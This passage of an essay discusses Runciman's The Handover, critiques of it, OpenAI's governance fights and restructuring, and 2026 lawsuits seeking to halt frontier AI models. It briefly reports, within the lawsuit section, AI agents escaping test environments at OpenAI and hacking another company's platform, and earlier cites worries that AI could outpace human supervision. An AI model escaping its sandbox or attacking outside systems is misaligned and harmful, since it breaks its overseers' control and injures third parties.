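Eagleton rejects Runciman's premise that the state was ever independent. He thinks it has always served a particular class, opening up markets for investors and using force to secure cheap labour. Runciman writes that "we" handed over control, and Eagleton asks whether this "we" includes the millions of Indians who died as a result of British colonialism. He calls the process a "smash-and-grab". In his view, the autonomous state in *The Handover* is a political aspiration that Runciman presents as history. Applied to AI, this argument would mean the danger is that some people use the machines to rule others.

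Some of AI's advocates hope for something like this. Farrell and Shalizi quote Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who wrote in 2025 that managers would soon be able to say "jump" and have millions of AI agents ask how high. Ball noted that the technology was arriving just as Republicans were advancing the theory that the president holds executive power absolutely. A president with such agents would have more control over the state than any predecessor.

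The best reply is to accept Eagleton's history and consider what AI would do to the class he describes. A ruling class that needs workers and soldiers has to make some concessions to them. If AI removes that need, the class can stop making concessions, and the state will have escaped the control of nearly everyone, even if a few people still run it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that those few would stay in charge for long, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for its owners to supervise. They also mention the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so their example shows only that one ruling class can replace another.

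Runciman comes closest to an answer on the first page of his introduction, where he finds it frightening that superhuman machines might serve people without a conscience, and more frightening that the machines might start making decisions for themselves. He therefore recognises the danger that concerns Eagleton but ranks it second, though he doesn't argue for that ranking there. He returned to the subject on his podcast in September 2023, when he and Lea Ypi discussed whether the state can be anything other than capitalist.

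Runciman also values the impersonal state because, as he told Lewis, individuals cannot capture it. But a state resists capture partly because a would-be dictator has to persuade or frighten so many of the people who run it. If AI systems did their jobs, the state might look more impersonal than ever, but one person who controlled those systems could capture it far more easily.

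## Where human political action can still matter

Runciman doesn't expect people to be able to rescue themselves unaided if states, corporations and AI join forces. He writes that the "merely human" will be relatively powerless to affect a world of human-like machines and machine-like organisations. People also can't simply prefer the human to the artificial, because states and corporations have shaped them for centuries. They will have to choose which artificial agents to side with by asking "which of them gives us the best chance of still being us".

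Smith takes Runciman to mean that states and corporations will be the best means of restraining AI, though Runciman's introduction doesn't say which side to pick. Donohoe thinks the balance between states and corporations is clear, because corporations depend on laws that states make. In a democracy, the state is also the only one of the three in which most people have a vote.

This may still only let people choose their master. Hobbes's subjects choose a ruler once and then must live with the result. Modern citizens have more agency if they can later change sides or alter the agent they have chosen. Runciman thinks they can alter it. At his conversation with Lewis, an audience member asked about teaching a course on whether AI is good or bad. Runciman replied that the answer depends on how people design the institutions that control AI.

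### Rewiring corporations

In the transcript of Lewis and Runciman, another questioner asks what people should do to get the right institutions, and Runciman uses climate change as an example. He says changing human behaviour is really hard, since people struggle even to put their recycling in the right bins. Rewiring corporations, he says, is not hard, "just very, very political", and he thinks changing how the 100 biggest corporate polluters behave would make a bigger difference.

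It closely matches the *Carbon Majors Report*, which the environmental disclosure organisation CDP published in 2017. That report traced 71 per cent of the world's industrial greenhouse-gas emissions since 1988 to 100 fossil-fuel producers. Industrial emissions leave out sources such as deforestation, so the producers' share of all emissions is lower. About nine-tenths of the emissions attributed to them came from customers burning the fuel, as Runciman had acknowledged.

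He didn't mention that many of the 100 are not corporations in the ordinary sense. The largest entry by far is China's coal industry, followed by Saudi Aramco and Gazprom, and state-owned producers account for more than half of the total. It is harder for people to enlist the state against a corporation that the state owns, and a voter in Leeds has no say over a Chinese coal mine. The example shows that a small number of organisations make decisions with enormous effects, but not that changing them is easy or avoids the problem of human behaviour. If a company stops selling oil to people who still want it, they may just go to another supplier.

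Runciman's argument may apply better to AI than to oil. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and most of them are American, so changing the rules for five or six boards could affect much of the industry. Kapoor and his colleagues also urge institutional reform, though they are less worried about superintelligence than many who want to change how these companies are governed.

### The impersonal state under Trump

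Runciman gave Lewis two ways to stop a president from starting a nuclear war. The first was not to elect Donald Trump, and the second was to change the infrastructure that turns a president's order into a launch. A year later American voters elected Trump again, so only changing the infrastructure remained.

Besides warning about nuclear weapons, he also thought Trump was making an impersonal state personal. Federal AI policy in late 2026 gives that warning some support. In September, the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying that he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the US far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Congress had not regulated AI, so companies trying to work out what the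 federal government would require had to rely largely on the president's latest remarks.

Presidents have always changed their minds, however, and other parts of the American state acted without waiting for this president. State attorneys general investigated AI companies and took them to court while the White House was encouraging the companies to police themselves. Runciman would hope for roughly this from an impersonal state, though it owes a lot to American federalism, since a country with one government and one prosecutor would have had fewer officials able to act.

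An impersonal state protects people from a bad ruler, but it can also leave them with nobody to blame. When an office works the same way whoever is in it, a citizen who receives a wrong decision may never find out who made it. AI makes this worse, and Runciman's third suggestion is about how to use AI without losing track of who is responsible.

### Choices and answers

Runciman wants people to keep choices distinct from answers. They can delegate complicated decisions to machines but should not hand over responsibility for those decisions. Tim Adams's review of *The Handover* includes the everyday example of a refused insurance claim.

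Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to estimate the probability that each claim is fraudulent. The estimate is an answer to a factual question, and the system may be much better at it than any employee. But the insurer also has to decide how high the probability must be before it refuses a claim. If it refuses claims with an 80 per cent chance of being fraudulent, one in five of the people it turns away at that level will be honest, even if the estimates are perfectly accurate. If it raises the threshold to 95 per cent, one in 20 at that level will be honest, but it will pay more fraudulent claims. No calculation can settle which threshold is better, because that depends on how the company weighs an honest customer's loss against its own. Someone in the company chose the threshold, so an employee who tells a customer that the computer refused the claim is presenting that person's choice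 as the computer's answer.

Accountability means the customer can find out who made the decision, demand reasons for it, and in some way punish or remove the person responsible. A right of appeal to a human provides this only if that person can overturn the decision and has time to look at it. Someone who approves 500 refusals a day doesn't have time to look at each one properly and is there mostly to take the blame.

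Donohoe quotes Runciman's conclusion that the modern world depends on collective agencies that can take decisions "and carry responsibility for those decisions". A company can pay damages and a government can lose an election. An AI system can make decisions but can do neither, so its owner has to carry the responsibility. This is a reason for the law to treat an insurer's AI as the insurer's instrument, however independently it acts.

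### Better answers or better accountability

Eagleton reports that Runciman sees two ways to reduce the harm that poor political decisions do. States could give AI more political power, which would produce better answers but make government less accountable and less humane. Or they could expand public participation, which would have the opposite effects.

For some decisions, this does seem to be the choice. An air-defence system is useless if it has to explain its decisions to a committee, and a public vote may reject a carbon tax that nearly every economist recommends. But Runciman himself has given a good reason to doubt that the trade-off holds in general. In a 2018 argument against government by experts, quoted in Lall (2018), *Why are we comparing the virtues of democracy Vs epistocracy?*, he wrote that the randomness of democracy "protects us against getting stuck with truly bad ideas",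 because something else always comes along to disrupt them.

If that is right, accountability is one way a state gets better answers. An AI system might make each decision better than voters would and still do worse over 30 years if nobody could remove it when it was wrong. Mao's officials faced no voters, and the harvest figures they sent to the capital were disastrously wrong. The public can also be right when the government is wrong. Eagleton recounts Runciman's example of the British public refusing to believe that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Runciman replies that the wider consequences of the Iraq war can't be reduced to a factual question like that. This is fair, but the government was no better than the public at judging those consequences.

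AI could also make participation better informed. Lionel Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI agents to check a politician's statements against the evidence and the politician's earlier statements. Most people now leave this work to journalists because it takes time and expertise. Page also describes a bad scenario somewhat like *1984*. The same technology could serve either purpose, since a system that can compare everything a minister has said can also compare everything a dissident has said. The political philosopher Danielle Allen, in ECPS's *Prof. Allen*, thinks that democratic institutions can still shape AI, provided they strengthen rather than diminish human judgment.

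Runciman explored one way to do this in a September 2025 episode of his podcast *Fixing Democracy*, with Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext. The episode was about citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen at random answer political questions much as a jury does. Members can spend weeks on one subject and question experts about it, so more participation need not mean less knowledge. Runciman and Chwalisz also discussed how to encourage politicians to listen to the result. This is a serious difficulty, because an assembly that a minister can ignore improves the answer but not accountability.

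AI companies have run into the same problem with their own consultations. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticises an OpenAI call for proposals to have representative members of the public politely discuss questions that the labs find troublesome. The questions left out who decides on the release of new models and who gets the money, and the results would not be binding unless OpenAI chose to make them so. The article argues that actual democracy involves a struggle over power and resources.

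The trade-off therefore exists for urgent or highly technical decisions, but it does not hold in every case. Its severity depends partly on whether citizens have their own AI and whether anyone has to act on what they decide.

### Is Runciman telling people to accept their lot?

Eagleton would not be satisfied with citizens' assemblies. He accuses Runciman of political quietism, the calm acceptance of things as they are. He takes *The Handover* to mean that any attempt to close the gap between the state and the people must fail, because a state that became human would no longer be a state. Runciman offers a choice between an imperfect state and no state, and warns of riots and demagogues if the crowd takes over. Eagleton concludes that the book teaches people to accept that their distance from power is for their own good.

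Much of Runciman's work suggests that he does not want the masses kept at a distance. In *Lowering the voting age*, he recalls proposing to bring some fresh life to democracy by giving children the vote from the age of six, which would add millions of primary-school pupils to the electorate. Audiences were outraged. Some objected that children were too ill-informed and unpredictable to vote, and others that they were too predictable and would vote for the left. He also told Lewis's audience to change how the world's largest polluters work.

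This reply answers the charge of passivity better than it answers Eagleton's political objection. Giving children the vote would enlarge the electorate but leave the government's relationship with owners and investors unchanged. Eagleton wants people to consider economic planning, and Runciman has little to offer someone who thinks ownership is the main problem. Runciman does leave room for a fight over corporate power. He thinks people act effectively only through organisations, so the fight over OpenAI is a good test of what such action can achieve.

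### Who controls OpenAI

Runciman cited the dismissal of Sam Altman by OpenAI's directors on 17 November 2023 as evidence that a company's internal structure matters. He said it was a bit like being fired by ChatGPT. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, and its board had a duty to its mission instead of to shareholders. The board had only six directors, so the three most worried about AI needed to win over just one of the others. Microsoft, one of the biggest investors, learned of the dismissal a minute before it happened.

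Four days later Altman was back. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, attributes this to an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors, and notes that most of the directors who had removed him soon left. The structure let the board dismiss Altman, but the board could not make anybody work for his replacement. Nearly all the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board would have had little left to govern without them.

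The episode therefore counts against Runciman's claim about boards and his claim that people are relatively powerless without an organisation. Several hundred employees overruled OpenAI's board in less than a week. They could do so because the company needed them, and gradual disempowerment would remove that kind of influence. A board that dismissed its chief executive after AI had taken over most of the research would have less to fear from a walkout. The staff also used their power to restore a chief executive whom directors with a duty to the mission had dismissed, not to push for greater caution.

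OpenAI then tried to change the structure, and first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California had to review the plan, and took more than a year to agree not to object to a revised version. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced that the state had won concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets.

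The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company's board and received a stake worth about $130 billion. It can also veto new model releases, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. OpenAI's public consultation had left out this question, among others. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), critics of the original plan counted 20 concessions. They considered the most important to be a requirement that directors put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in safety and security decisions. They still thought the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, but substantially better than the first proposal.

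Special shares let the Foundation keep control of the company's board even if it sells its whole stake, according to Bracy (2026) in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, but that formal control matters less when the two boards are nearly the same people. A year after the deal, *OpenAI Report Card*, which was written by critics, found that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. One of the other two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who was not on both boards. Most of the directors voting on whether to block a model would therefore also be directors of the company that wanted to sell it.

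Runciman was right that structure matters, or OpenAI would not have spent so long trying to change its own. But in 2023 that structure failed as soon as staff and investors resisted it. Two state governments back the version agreed in 2025, which may make it more durable. Anthropic will provide another test. When it became a publicly traded company in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint most of the directors. Stokel-Walker asks who gets to say no when commercial interests and the company's mission conflict.

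### Asking a court to stop

On 12 November 2026, a week before Anthropic's flotation, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The suit is a very clear example of what Runciman means by picking the state's side against corporations. The plaintiffs are themselves organisations, such as Public Citizen, Inc., rather than private individuals, which fits his view that people need artificial agents to take on other artificial agents.

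The legal argument relies on California's law against unfair business practices. The nonprofits claim that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to public health and enjoyment, and that they themselves have had to divert resources to deal with it. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July incident in which hundreds of AI agents escaped their test environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI took days to discover it. (A board's veto over new releases is no help with a model that escapes before anyone has asked to release it.)

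Much of the rest of the case relies on the defendants' own statements. The complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that in the meantime "there will be great companies created". It cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes really badly. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

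A judge may well hesitate to halt a national industry under a state consumer law, particularly over harm that has mostly not happened yet. An order also wouldn't bind developers in China. Narrower cases have a better chance. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes two. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and in October eight states sued the company over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. The eight states also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

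After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The judge had not ruled, and the company was also dealing with the aftermath of the July escape, so the pause can't be credited to Florida alone. But the company did pause while several parts of the state were pressing it to.

### What the midterms showed

The nonprofits sued shortly after midterm elections in which Democrats won both houses of Congress and AI was a newly prominent issue. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. These worries are more immediate than the end of humanity, and they concern what companies and governments are already doing with AI.

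Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Democratic victory is therefore weak evidence that Americans voted to restrain AI. Transformer also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups that favour AI safety did well. Those results suggest that the companies cannot simply buy the Congress they want, though they don't prove that either side's spending changed many votes.

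According to Transformer, strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The new Congress takes over in January 2027, and any bill it passes will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.
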